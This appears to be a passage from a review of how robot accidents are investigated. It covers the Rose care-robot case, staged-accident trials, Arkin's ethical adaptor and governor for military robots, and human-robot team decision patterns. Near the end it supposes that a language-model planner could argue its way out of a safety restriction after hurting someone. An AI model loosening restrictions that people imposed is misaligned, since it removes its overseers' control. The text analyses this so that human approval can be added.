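Winfield and colleagues work through the case of the elderly woman whose care robot didn't call for help. They name her Rose. She tells the investigators that she climbed on a chair to reach an upper kitchen cupboard, slipped and fell. She remembers nothing after that. Her neighbour Barbara, who found her, was too shocked to notice the robot. A paramedic saw it moving between the living area and the kitchen for no obvious purpose. Michelle, the cleaner, was the last person to see Rose before the fall. She says she wiped the whole robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex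 requires. Rose's doctor reports that she has become more forgetful.

The robot's log for the previous 24 hours contains the repeated losses of contact with the home hub mentioned earlier and faulty data from the camera and navigation sensors. The robot asked aloud for help with the connection several times, but Rose most likely didn't understand the problem. The log has no entry for the fall.

The team decides that there were two accidents, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm, and draws a separate graph for each. In the first graph, Rose wanted something from a high cupboard, climbed on a chair, slipped and fell. The robot does not appear in this graph, and the team concludes that it didn't cause the fall. If they had treated the whole afternoon as one accident, they might have blamed the robot for the injury, or cleared it of all blame because Rose slipped by herself.

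That conclusion depends heavily on the memory of a forgetful woman who had just hurt herself. The log could support her account if it showed that the robot was in another room when she fell. But the log has no entry for the fall, so the investigators know only that it happened after Michelle saw Rose and before Barbara came in.

The second graph is longer, because there were four ways for the robot to learn that Rose needed help.

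| How the robot could have found out | Why it didn't | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rose calls out | She was too weak to be heard more than two metres away, and the robot was further off | Paramedics' account of her condition |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | Faulty data in the log, Michelle's account |
| Sensors in the flat report the fall | Their data reached the robot through the hub, and that connection had failed | Lost connections in the log |
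| Rose's alarm bracelet sends a signal | She had forgotten to put it on, and its signal also went through the hub | Early findings at the scene, design of the system |

Even if the robot had heard Rose or detected her fall, it could not have called anyone. Its designers had given it several ways to notice a fall, but its only way to call for help also depended on the hub.

Winfield and colleagues write that the lost connections coincided with the fall, but because the fault was intermittent, the investigators need more exact timing. If the connection came back for five minutes while Rose was lying on the floor, the lost connections don't explain why the robot made no call then. The team should mark every outage on a timeline and look for a better estimate of when she fell, perhaps from a kitchen motion sensor whose readings the hub had stored.

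The analysis also doesn't explain why the robot was wandering. The robot might have been looking for Rose or a better signal, or following faulty navigation data. Investigators could tell which from a log of its decisions. In a later version of the paper, Winfield and colleagues add that the robot's AI software should be transparent and traceable to support this kind of analysis.

### Testing two of the links

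If Rose had not climbed on the chair, she would not have slipped off it, so the link between the chair and the fall stays in the graph.

The link between the forgotten bracelet and the missing alarm is harder to judge. If Rose had been wearing the bracelet, there would still have been no alarm, because the connection through the hub had failed and the signal could not have reached the robot. By the simple test, forgetting the bracelet was not a cause. But the same test also rules out the hub failure as a cause of the missing signal, since even with a working hub, Rose would not have been wearing the bracelet and it would have sent nothing. If neither was a cause, nothing explains why the robot received no signal from the bracelet, which can't be right.

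Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes are present and each is enough by itself. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the usual solution, which is to test one cause while supposing the other is absent. If the hub had been working, the bracelet would have made a difference, so forgetting it belongs in the graph. If Rose had been wearing the bracelet, a working hub would have made a difference, so the failed connection belongs there too.

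According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple account that defines causes by what would have happened without them. Investigators don't have to settle that debate, but before ruling out a factor after one failed test, they should check whether another fault is hiding its effect. If Rose's team had ruled out the forgotten bracelet and repaired only the hub, the bracelet alarm would have failed again the next time she forgot to wear it.

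The hub's failure was enough to prevent any alarm, but the alarm might have failed even with a working hub. The robot would then have received data from the flat's sensors, but its fall detector also relied on the robot's own sensors, which were damaged. Nobody can tell from the log whether the remaining data would have been enough to detect the fall. The team could find out by putting the same robot, with the same damaged sensors, in a flat with a working hub and dropping a dummy on the kitchen floor.

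The fictional team makes six recommendations, in order of priority:

1. Give the robot a backup connection, such as a mobile phone module.
2. Have the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose.
3. Let the hub make an emergency call itself when the bracelet sends a signal.
4. Make the robot's microphones more sensitive.
5. Have the robot remind Rose to put on her bracelet every day.
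6. Advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot.

The first three recommendations are the most valuable because they remove the dependence on a single connection. The fourth would reduce privacy, since a microphone that picks up a weak cry from further away will also pick up more conversation. The sixth is addressed to the wrong person, because Michelle was following the complex's rules on infection control. The complex has to change those rules, and the manufacturer has to name a cleaning product that doesn't harm the sensors.

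All six items on the list concern the alarm, and none would make Rose less likely to fall, although her fall has its own graph. Moving the things she uses to a lower shelf could reduce that risk and would be cheaper than anything on the list.

### The staged accidents

Rose's case shows how the procedure should work, but the same people wrote both the evidence and the conclusion. To see how people manage with less convenient evidence, the RoboTIPS project staged accidents and had volunteers investigate them.

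The first exercise dealt only with witnesses and used no robot. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes 22 online interviews from November 2020, in which each participant played Rose's 70-year-old neighbour. A researcher told the story with drawings and let participants decide what to do at Rose's door and after finding her on the floor. The researcher then removed the picture, moved the story to the next day, and had the manager of the complex ask participants what they had seen and done.

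In the flat, all the participants heard the robot say that it could not connect to the internet. Minutes later, several did not mention that the robot had spoken or come closer, even when the researcher prompted them. Webb and colleagues had recorded the calls, so they could compare each person's memory with what had happened. After a real accident, investigators can make this comparison only if the robot logs its own speech and movements.

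Seven participants also tried to find out what was wrong with the robot or to get it back online, for example by looking for a reset button. A helpful neighbour could do the same after a real accident and erase anything in the robot's temporary memory. The recorder should log restarts and button presses, and investigators should ask every witness what they touched.

The method may have caused some of the forgetting. The participants were looking at drawings on a screen at home or at work, where phones and other people could distract them, and may have paid less attention than they would to a real robot beside an injured friend. On the other hand, real witnesses usually give their accounts much later. Some participants also seemed to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only two checked whether Rose's door was unlocked, while several went home to fetch their robot first.

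The first staged accident with a physical robot was a pilot in April 2022 at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which Winfield describes on his blog. Five colleagues played the injured resident, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager, while a Pepper robot moved around aimlessly. All five were men, so the resident, Rose, was renamed Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole story when the others came upon the accident. Two investigators from Oxford then inspected the robot and the scene, read the log and interviewed the witnesses, whose testimony was "not always reliable". They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident and recommended some changes to how the home operated.

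Winfield withheld the detailed findings because the team wanted to use the same accident again. The full trial followed on 15 July 2022, with five amateur actors, a Pepper robot running a fixed program, and two investigators who were experts in accident investigation and robot safety. According to the project's news page, RoboTIPS (2025), the investigators too correctly identified the robot's role. The researchers said they were drafting a full report for a journal, but the project's list of *publications and useful links* has no separate report of this trial. Without one, readers can't check which conclusions came from the log and which from the interviews.

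In June 2023, the project turned to psychological harm with the case of a girl whose attachment to her robot dog became addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the researchers staged only the investigation. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators found the cause of the misbehaviour from the testimony and the log. This kind of harm has no moment of impact that investigators can look for in the log. The log can show what the dog did and when its behaviour changed, but investigators still need the girl's family or a psychologist to tell them how she changed.

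### The exoskeleton trial

The trial of 21 February 2024 is the only one with a detailed published account. Winfield and colleagues staged two accidents in a mock warehouse with an upper-body exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to lift heavy boxes. Paul, the wearer, argues and scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him with the strength of the machine, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting boxes without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face. He says he tried to protect himself but the exoskeleton kept him from moving his arms.

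Six of the 12 values in the log concerned the wearer's intentions: the muscle signals from the biceps and triceps of both arms, and the decision signals that activated the left and right elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A small computer in the exoskeleton sent the data to a laptop by Bluetooth.

The investigators had low confidence in their findings about the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, so Paul might not have pushed Mike, but without the muscle data they couldn't be sure. The log could have missed a shove that lasted less than a second and fell between two readings. It also covered only the elbows, and a man can push someone with his shoulders and body while keeping his elbows still. Even complete muscle data might not have settled the question, because Paul would tense his arms both to push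 Mike and to brace himself against a push from Mike.

The investigators were highly confident in their explanation of the second accident. All the values in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right; the researchers had disconnected it as part of the plan. The investigators also noted that Paul had broken the company's safety rules by working alone.

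They made four recommendations:

- Co-workers must keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
- A senior manager's instruction to stop work, or to wait for a supervisor, must be binding.
- The manufacturer should add a fail-safe so that a power failure can't make the exoskeleton freeze under load.
- The exoskeleton should sound an alarm if its muscle sensors have failed.

The first two recommendations would probably have prevented the scuffle from causing an injury and Paul from working alone. The third limits the harm from a power failure, but none of the recommendations addresses why the power failed. In a real investigation, the team would have to continue the graph below "power lost" and look for a flat battery, a loose connector or a cable that Mike had pulled during the scuffle. The fourth recommendation came from an unplanned fault, which is one reason to stage accidents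 with real machines. However, it may address the wrong part, because the published account shows only that the muscle data did not reach the log, not that the sensors failed.

### A heartbeat and better tools

The discussion after the trial showed that a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. If the Bluetooth connection had dropped, the laptop might have written the same zeros while the exoskeleton worked perfectly. Winfield and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss.

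The investigators' high confidence was still reasonable because they had evidence besides the log. Paul said he couldn't move his arms, and the paramedic found the exoskeleton too stiff to move, neither of which a dropped Bluetooth connection would explain.

To show whether a robot was on when its readings were zero, Winfield and colleagues propose a heartbeat, a regular entry that means only that the robot has power and is working. If the heartbeat continues while the readings are zero, the robot was on and the fault lies in the sensors or the recording. If the heartbeat stops, the robot, the recorder or the connection between them may have failed. The recorder's own regular entries can narrow this down by showing whether the recorder was still running.

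| Robot's heartbeat | Recorder's heartbeat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Continues | Both were working, so a zero is either a true reading or a sensor fault |
| Stops | Continues | The robot lost power or crashed, or the connection between them failed |
| Stops | Stops | The recorder failed, and the robot may or may not have failed too |

The robot could keep the last few minutes of heartbeats in its own permanent memory to distinguish between the two explanations in the second row. The heartbeats would continue through a connection failure but stop in a power failure. The recorder should also leave a field blank when it receives no data, rather than enter zero, because zero is a normal torque for an arm at rest.

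The two investigators had trouble understanding the muscle and control data, and asked for a tool that could plot the values over time or animate them. This would help, but an animation can also show movement that nobody recorded. If the log has one elbow position per second, the software has to fill in the movement in between, so a smooth animation of Paul's arm would leave out a quick shove and still look convincing. The tool should mark the recorded moments and show the rest as an estimate.

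The investigators also missed having an expert on exoskeletons, who could have put precise questions to the manufacturer. The project's instructions for staging accidents treat robotics expertise as inessential because the aims and process are the same in every investigation. This trial suggests that anyone who has to read the log does need that expertise.

Whether to read the log before interviewing the witnesses is harder to decide. The investigators later thought they should have read it first, because they could then have asked more specific questions. But they also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, since it records only part of what happened. An investigator who has already seen that the elbows did not move may stop listening when Mike describes the push.

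A sensible compromise is to interview each witness twice. The investigator holds the first interview soon after the accident, before reading the log, and asks for an open account. The forgetting that Webb and colleagues observed is a good reason not to delay this interview. After reading the log, the investigator returns with specific questions, such as what Paul felt during the second in which the values fell to zero. If there is time for only one interview, one member of the team can read the log while another talks to the witnesses, and they can compare notes before drawing conclusions.

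### How much the trials prove

In the pilot and the three main trials, the investigators generally worked out what had happened. None of the trials had a comparison group that investigated the same accident without a log, so nobody knows how much the log helped. In the exoskeleton case, Paul's frozen arms already suggested that the machine had failed, and a good investigator might have guessed a power loss from the interviews alone.

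The investigators were not entirely independent either. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, says that Carl Macrae led the investigations in all three main trials. Macrae is an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare, which makes the trials more realistic in one respect. But he also co-wrote the 2020 paper that worked out Rose's case, and the first main trial used the same story. Even if the team changed the causes for the staged version, he was not a typical test subject.

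Conditions were also unusually favourable. Two people carried out each investigation. In the exoskeleton trial, the accident and the inquiry took place on the same day, and every witness was available. The exoskeleton's manufacturer helped to plan the event, and one of the paper's authors played the manufacturer's representative. Nobody had a reason to hide the log, and the investigators did not have to fight for it in court, unlike the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case. For safety, the researchers cut the exoskeleton's power while Paul was not moving a box, so the log could not show a loaded arm followed by a sudden loss of power, the pattern investigators should look for in a real accident of this kind.

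A better test would give many teams the same witness interviews, photographs and scene, and give the log to a randomly chosen half. The researchers would count the real causes each team found and the false ones it added. If 50% of teams succeeded without the log and 80% with it, the study would need about 40 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for live enactments but feasible with recorded interviews and an online format like the one Webb and colleagues used. A third group could receive a log from a robot with a faulty sensor. If those teams did worse than the teams without a log, the investigators' worry about persuasive data would be well founded.

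### Records from real accidents

Winfield and colleagues cite a study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines in Finland between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. Only about 20% happened while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance. Unlike the staged accidents, many happened while someone was trying to fix a problem. A recorder should therefore keep running whenever the motors can move, because one that switches off in maintenance mode would miss some of the most dangerous moments.

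Accident statistics can't replace a record of each case. Between 2000 and 2013, US regulators collected 10,624 reports of adverse events in more than 1.75 million robotic surgeries. The reports include 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. These totals don't show how many of the deaths resulted from a malfunction. To find out, investigators would have to build a graph for each death and test whether the patient would have survived if the machine had worked.

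Automated cars have received the most thorough investigations. By 2020, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates air accidents, had examined five of their crashes. An engineer could use the snapshot recovered after the Key Largo crash to test whether the car would have stopped if its software had reacted differently to the same data. But the driver had bent down to look for his phone, and the lawsuit also depended on whether Tesla shared responsibility for what he did. To decide that, someone has to judge whether he would have kept his eyes on the road in a car without Autopilot. The car's data can't settle this because no sensor recorded what he expected the car to do.

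## Making a robot revise its behaviour after causing harm

An accident investigation may take months, and the robot may return to work long before it ends. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to limit the danger in the meantime by removing some of a robot's options when it causes more harm than it predicted. He developed the software for armed military robots, with money from the US Army Research Office. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) said they expected the method to work in other areas too, such as care of the elderly.

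### The four parts of Arkin's architecture

The adaptor is one of four ethical components that Arkin (2009) describes in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*:

- The *ethical governor* checks an action just before the robot carries it out and blocks it if it breaks a rule.
- *Ethical behavioural control* builds the rules into the robot's individual behaviours, so that fewer forbidden actions reach the governor.
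- The *ethical adaptor* restricts the robot after it has caused unexpected harm.
- The *responsibility advisor* tells operators what they will have to answer for and makes them accept it.

In the military version, the rules come from the laws of war and the mission's orders. The governor permits force only if no prohibition applies and at least one order requires it. It then looks for the option that does the least damage to civilians. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was a protected site.

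Ethical behavioural control is harder to achieve. Lecture slides from Tufts University quote Arkin's requirement that a behaviour obey the rules in every "discernible" situation. A robot that can't tell a sleeping person from a pile of blankets could meet this requirement and still hurt someone.

The governor uses a prediction of the harm an action will do, and the adaptor later compares that prediction with the result. The robot therefore has to store each prediction before it acts. It should keep this copy outside the ethical black box, because an adaptor that read from the black box would break the one-way rule.

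### From human guilt to a number

Arkin based the adaptor on guilt because guilt concerns a particular act and can lead people to behave better afterwards. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, take their formula from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who modelled the probability *P* that a person feels guilty in a given situation:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

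Here *β* is the situation's power to cause guilt, *θ* is the person's threshold for feeling it, and *a* is a weight for the situation. If *β* equals *θ*, the probability is 50%. If *a* is 1 and *β* is 2 higher than *θ*, the probability is 88%.

The adaptor uses the right-hand side as an amount of guilt instead of converting it into a probability:

*Guilt* = *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* = *σ*₁*β*₁ + *σ*₂*β*₂ + *σ*₃*β*₃ + *σ*₄*β*₄ + *τ*

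The four *β* values measure different kinds of harm, and each *σ* sets the weight of one kind. The operator can add criticism of the robot's conduct through *τ*. The factor *a* shrinks as the mission becomes more important. Even if the original formula describes people well, that doesn't validate the new one, which measures a different quantity and uses weights the designers chose arbitrarily.

Before calculating an amount, the adaptor checks whether there is anything to feel guilty about. For each type of harm *i*, it compares the observed harm *d* with the predicted harm *d̂*:

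*d*(*i*) − *d̂*(*i*) > *t*(*i*)

The tolerance *t* sets how large an underestimate the robot may make without consequences. At a tolerance of zero, any unexpected injury counts.

The adaptor adds each new amount to a running total, which can only rise during a mission unless an operator intervenes. Each group of weapons has its own threshold, and the most destructive group has the lowest. When the total passes a group's threshold, the adaptor disables that group for the rest of the mission. If the total reaches its maximum, the adaptor disables all the weapons. The robot may stay in the field and do other work, such as reconnaissance.

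### A worked illustration

The following example applies the method to a hospital delivery robot, using invented values. Both *θ* and *τ* are 0, and *a* is 1. When the total exceeds 40, the robot loses its fast driving mode. Above 70, it may no longer carry heavy loads, and above 90, it may not drive at all. In both incidents, the robot predicted that it would touch nobody and break nothing.

| | First incident | Second incident |
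|---|---|---|
| What happened | Robot hits a patient and breaks a drip stand | Robot hits a visitor |
| People hit, at 5 points each | 5 | 5 |
| People hit beyond the prediction, at 40 each | 40 | 40 |
| Objects broken beyond the prediction, at 10 each | 10 | 0 |
| Guilt added | 55 | 45 |
| Running total | 55 | 100 |
| Restriction | No fast driving | No heavy loads and no driving |

Most of the points come from the robot's failure to predict the harm. If it had correctly predicted that it would hit the patient and break the stand, there would have been no underestimate, and the adaptor would have added nothing. The governor is responsible for preventing harm that the robot foresees. A robot could therefore avoid guilt by always predicting the worst, but the governor uses the same predictions and would then block many of its actions.

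The importance factor is harder to defend. If the robot had hit the patient during an urgent delivery, with *a* set to 0.5, the first incident would have added only 27.5 points and the robot could have gone on driving fast, even though the patient would have been hurt just as badly.

For a hospital robot, unlike one on a military mission, someone must also decide when the total should return to zero. If the total resets every night, a robot that hurts someone slightly each day starts every morning without restrictions. If it never resets, minor bumps over several years will eventually immobilise a robot that has become quite safe. It is probably best to let a person reset the total after reviewing the incidents.

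### What the simulation showed

Arkin and colleagues tested the adaptor with a simulated unmanned helicopter that had three groups of weapons and a maximum guilt of 100. Before its first attack, it predicted no civilian deaths and no excessive damage. Afterwards, troops on the ground found that two civilians had died, and the robot detected serious damage to a building. The adaptor calculated:

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

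The first term covers casualties on the robot's own side, of which there were none. The others cover the two civilian deaths, the underestimate of civilian casualties and the underestimate of structural damage. The adaptor disabled the most destructive weapons. In a second attack with less destructive weapons, the robot again killed more civilians than it had predicted. Its guilt reached the maximum, and the adaptor disabled the remaining weapons.

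This shows that the software applied its restrictions in the intended order, but not that the restrictions saved anyone. The researchers describe the values as arbitrary and the test as a proof of concept. They report no comparison with a robot that lacked the adaptor, and the first restriction did not prevent the second set of deaths. A useful test would compare many simulated missions with and without the adaptor, counting both the harm done and the necessary actions the robot failed to take.

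The infinite weight in the calculation is meant to ensure that any casualty on the robot's own side produces maximum guilt. However, in the arithmetic most computers use for decimals, zero times infinity gives "not a number", and so does any sum that includes it. A test of whether that value exceeds 100 is always false, so a programmer who copied the formula literally would produce a robot that the adaptor never restricted. The prototype must have handled this case differently, since its restrictions worked. A separate rule that sets the total to the maximum after any casualty on the robot's own side is safer.

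The formula can also produce negative guilt when *β* is below *θ*. The total is supposed only to rise, so the program has to replace negative results with zero.

The other problem is the weight given to each harm. An unexpected amount of damage to a building adds 25 points before scaling, while a civilian death adds 1 unless it also counts as an underestimate. The importance of the mission then reduces the total further.

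| Importance of mission | *a* | Guilt from the first attack | Identical attacks needed to exceed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

Importance counts twice, because the third and fourth types of harm include only harm above the level that the target's importance allows. A builder who wants importance to matter should include it in only one place, where a reviewer can see its effect.

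### During the mission and after it

The adaptor changes what the robot may do, but not how it predicts harm. In the illustration, the hospital robot drives more slowly after the first incident. If it hit the patient because it can't see round a corner, that problem remains until someone finds the cause and corrects it.

Arkin's design includes an *after-action reflection*, which would examine what caused the guilt after a mission and could add new prohibitions to the governor. But Arkin and colleagues had not implemented this step. Their prototype performs only the automatic restriction, so people would have to do the learning, using a record of the predictions, the observed harm and the source of each observation. How a team conducts such a review, and how engineers then verify a new rule, are separate problems.

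Keeping the two stages apart may make a robot's behaviour more predictable. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) allow no learned changes to the rules during a mission, and want the operator to receive an explanation of any new rule before the next mission. They are responding to the objection that nobody can fairly hold an operator responsible for a machine whose behaviour has become unpredictable. HCSS's policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) likewise suggests that a weapon may be more predictable if it can't learn during a mission.

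The adaptor alters the robot's behaviour during a mission only by removing options in a fixed order. The simulated helicopter can have all three, two, one or none of its weapon groups available, and an operator can learn in advance what each state means.

### What the responsibility advisor records

The responsibility advisor deals with the people who send the robot out. In the prototype, an operator goes through five steps:

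1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, which the system verifies.
2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. The system displays each order that could require the robot to use force, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts the orders one at a time.
4. The system displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
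5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must separately authorise any override that permits something the governor has forbidden. The operator sees an explanation of each rule the action would break and has to tick it off. The system then logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities, partly because operators who know this will happen may think harder before overriding. One person can stop the robot immediately, without having to read any explanations.

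Operators may also be able to lift a restriction imposed by the adaptor, provided they accept responsibility and submit to an outside review. But Arkin and colleagues generally advise against permitting forbidden force and say it may be wise to leave that option out. In Arkin's survey on military robots, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion.

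The override is flawed because it uses the logical operation "exclusive or", which reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an action and the operator overrides it to stop the robot. A moment later, the governor detects a bystander and withdraws its permission. If the override is still active, it reverses the prohibition and allows the robot to act. Separate commands for "permit" and "stop", with "stop" always taking priority, would prevent this.

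Arkin and colleagues had implemented only part of the advisor. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the system displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. They planned further experiments to test whether the advisor led people to follow the rules more closely.

A tick and a typed name show that someone had the chance to read a warning, but not that they understood it. An investigator would learn more if the system also logged the exact text on the screen, how long it stayed there and the reason the operator gave. If a nurse re-enabled the hospital robot's fast mode after the first incident, the log entry should include the guilt total and the incident that caused it, since she might not have known that the robot had hit anyone.

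The advisor could also create the "moral crumple zone" described earlier, in which an operator takes the blame for an error made elsewhere. Arkin and colleagues reduce this risk by also assigning responsibility to the people who write the rules and those who translate them into code. These people should sign the record too, because otherwise an investigator may find only the operator's name in it.

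### Whether the robot feels guilty

Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that "guilt" refers to the value of a variable and "by no means" implies that the robot experiences guilt as a person might.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defines "machine guilt" as whatever internal state prompts a robot to revise its representations after an error, whether or not the robot feels anything. Arkin's prototype doesn't quite meet even this definition, because its variable restricts the robot's actions without changing how the robot represents the world or predicts harm.

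*Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* argues that full moral autonomy would require a motivational component, and uses Arkin's architecture as an example of a robot without such autonomy. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, propose that a robot's morality should come from internal values rooted in its own body and develop through its interactions with others. Such a robot might adapt to situations its designers never considered. It would also be much harder to investigate, because nobody could look up its values in a table and change them.

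"Harm score" would still be a better name for the variable, because people may take "guilt" literally. In Arkin's survey, 40% of respondents held an autonomous robot responsible for its own errors to a significant or very significant extent. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin also warns that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines, which may have harmful effects. A patient who hears that the robot "feels guilty" about hitting her may trust it more than its driving justifies.

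### When the robot misjudges the harm

The adaptor responds only to harm that someone reports or the robot detects. In the simulation, troops had to find the dead civilians before the adaptor could respond. A hospital robot that bruises a patient without noticing will continue at full speed unless she complains or a nurse sees the bruise.

Arkin replies that the robot can combine its own sensors with reports from people, and that the system becomes less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or inaccurate. Arkin and colleagues consider a robot that can stop using its weapons after an unexpected result better than one that can't. This is a good reply when the robot registers more harm than it predicted, but it doesn't help when the robot fails to detect the harm at all, since the total then stays the same. A builder could treat missing information as a warning, for example by slowing the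 robot after any unexplained jolt until someone has checked.

The adaptor may also attribute harm to the robot that the robot did not cause, such as when a patient trips over her own slippers beside it. Accident investigators check whether the harm would have happened anyway, but the adaptor only compares predicted harm with observed harm. Complaints can also be mistaken or malicious, so the log should identify who made each one, and a person should be able to correct the total afterwards.

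### When the restriction does harm

Taking away a robot's options is safe only if doing less is harmless. This is often true of armed robots, but Arkin and colleagues say that a robot may act to defend soldiers under attack, and a robot that had reached its maximum guilt could not defend them.

The difficulty is greater in care work. A robot can let someone fall by standing still, as in the consequence engine's hole scenario. If a robot has bumped into two people and is no longer allowed to drive, it can't bring a glass of water to a third person who is choking.

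Arkin's design softens the restriction: the robot loses its most dangerous options first, guilt builds up more slowly on important missions, and an operator can intervene. But an override that needs two people may come too late in an emergency. For a care robot, it would be better to restrict only the function that caused the harm and to exempt calls for help from every restriction. A robot that bumped into people would then lose its fast mode but keep its phone connection, so it could still raise the alarm.

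### Norms the adaptor can't question

The adaptor can detect that an action did more harm than predicted, but not that its designers gave a civilian death too little weight or left out a type of harm altogether. For example, a care robot whose list covers only injuries and breakages may frighten a confused patient every night without raising its recorded harm score.

Arkin deliberately restricts the robot's freedom to revise its rules, because people can inspect fixed rules. He told Robohub that a robot using a logic of prohibitions, obligations and permissions can explain its reasoning to people, whereas one using neural networks may get good results without being able to explain them. The planned reflection after a mission could add prohibitions, but as described it would not reconsider the weights or check whether an existing rule was wrong.

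In a later project that goes somewhat further, *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) study how a robot can reconcile the different answers that ethical frameworks give, with moral emotions playing a part in the choice. This could make a robot less dependent on one set of rules. But a robot that chooses among frameworks its designers supplied can't find a fault that all of them share.

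There has been little chance to test the architecture in practice. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in his original report, which Schneier (2008) quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Communications of the ACM later reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department intended to use the system.

### Robots that criticise their own plans

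A robot that plans with a language model can revise its behaviour more flexibly than one with Arkin's adaptor, because it can produce an action that nobody listed in advance. The model writes a plan, and then the same model or a second one compares the plan, or its result, with a goal or a written rule. The planner receives the criticism as text and writes a new version.

Most revisions to a robot's behaviour after it causes harm are task corrections, which help it do its existing task better. If a care robot spills hot tea on a woman's lap, for example, either of two new rules might prevent another burn. "Hold the cup more level" is a task correction. "Never carry hot drinks over a person, even if the other route takes longer" is a moral revision, because it puts people's safety ahead of how well the robot does its task.

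Even correcting how a robot performs a task has uncertain results, as 2026 experiments by Karnik and colleagues show. Their correcting program made a robot arm's statements more accurate but did not help it complete more tasks. With a driving model, the program corrected reasoning about the scene and reduced collisions in the hardest simulated drives, but the results don't show that the model gave people's safety a higher priority.

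A correct revision may also fail to change what the robot does. The robot arm tested by Trinh and colleagues often failed even when its reasoning text was right. And a critic can only flag a danger it has recognised, which is a serious limit if it handles hazards as poorly as the driving model trained by Foutter and colleagues.

To test for moral revision, researchers could let a robot cause a simulated injury, have it revise its plan, and then place it in a different situation where the safe action is slower. A robot that had only corrected its grip on a cup would be no safer carrying a hot pan past a child. The researchers should compare the revised robot with one that received only task criticism and one that used an adaptor. If revision reduced injuries from 15% of episodes to 10%, each group would need about 700 episodes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

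Self-criticism also lacks the adaptor's main safeguard, because the adaptor can't loosen its restrictions during a mission. A language model could restrict the robot after it hits someone and, ten minutes later, write a plausible argument for driving fast again. The two methods would work better together. After an injury, a simple adaptor outside the language model's control would restrict the robot at once. The language model could propose a new rule, which would take effect only after people approved it. The recorder should store the original plan, the criticism and the revised plan separately, so that an investigator can check whether the revision changed the robot's movements or only the wording of its plan.

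## Sharing and reviewing moral decisions in a human-robot team

People can approve a robot's new rule, or stop the robot from acting on a bad one, only if the team has agreed beforehand who decides what. A hospital might let a delivery robot choose its route but have a nurse decide which of two patients gets their medicine first. Without this agreement, the robot's software decides by default, and the nurse may learn only after an accident that her managers thought she was in charge.

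Designers can record the agreement as a *team design pattern*, a reusable description of how people and machines divide a task, including its moral decisions. In *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues applied these patterns to moral decisions. The aim is *meaningful human control*, which means people can understand, influence and answer for what an autonomous system does.

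Researchers disagree about how much a machine may decide before people lose control. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) say that people must make every moral decision, meaning every decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. The machine may only carry out what people have already decided. But in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) accept that a machine may make all the decisions during a task, as long as its behaviour fits people's values and ethical guidelines and people feel in control.

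The disagreement matters most when people instruct a machine and then leave it to work alone. A guided torpedo carries out a decision made at launch. An unmanned boat with orders to neutralise any threat has to interpret "threat", so it arguably makes part of the decision itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that nobody can draw a precise boundary between carrying out a decision and making one.

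### Three ways to divide the decisions

Van der Waa and colleagues compare three patterns for a team that has to decide which patients get a hospital bed.

| | Advice | Handover | Supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The person makes every decision | The machine makes routine decisions and passes morally sensitive ones to the person | The machine makes every decision, following values that people gave it beforehand |
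| What the machine must be able to do | Predict what people would choose | Recognise a morally sensitive case | Resolve a morally sensitive case |
| How the person can step in | By ignoring the advice | By taking a case back from the machine | By changing the instructions before the next task |
| Main weakness | The person may follow bad advice and has as much work as before | The machine may fail to recognise a sensitive case | The person can't follow every decision or stop one |

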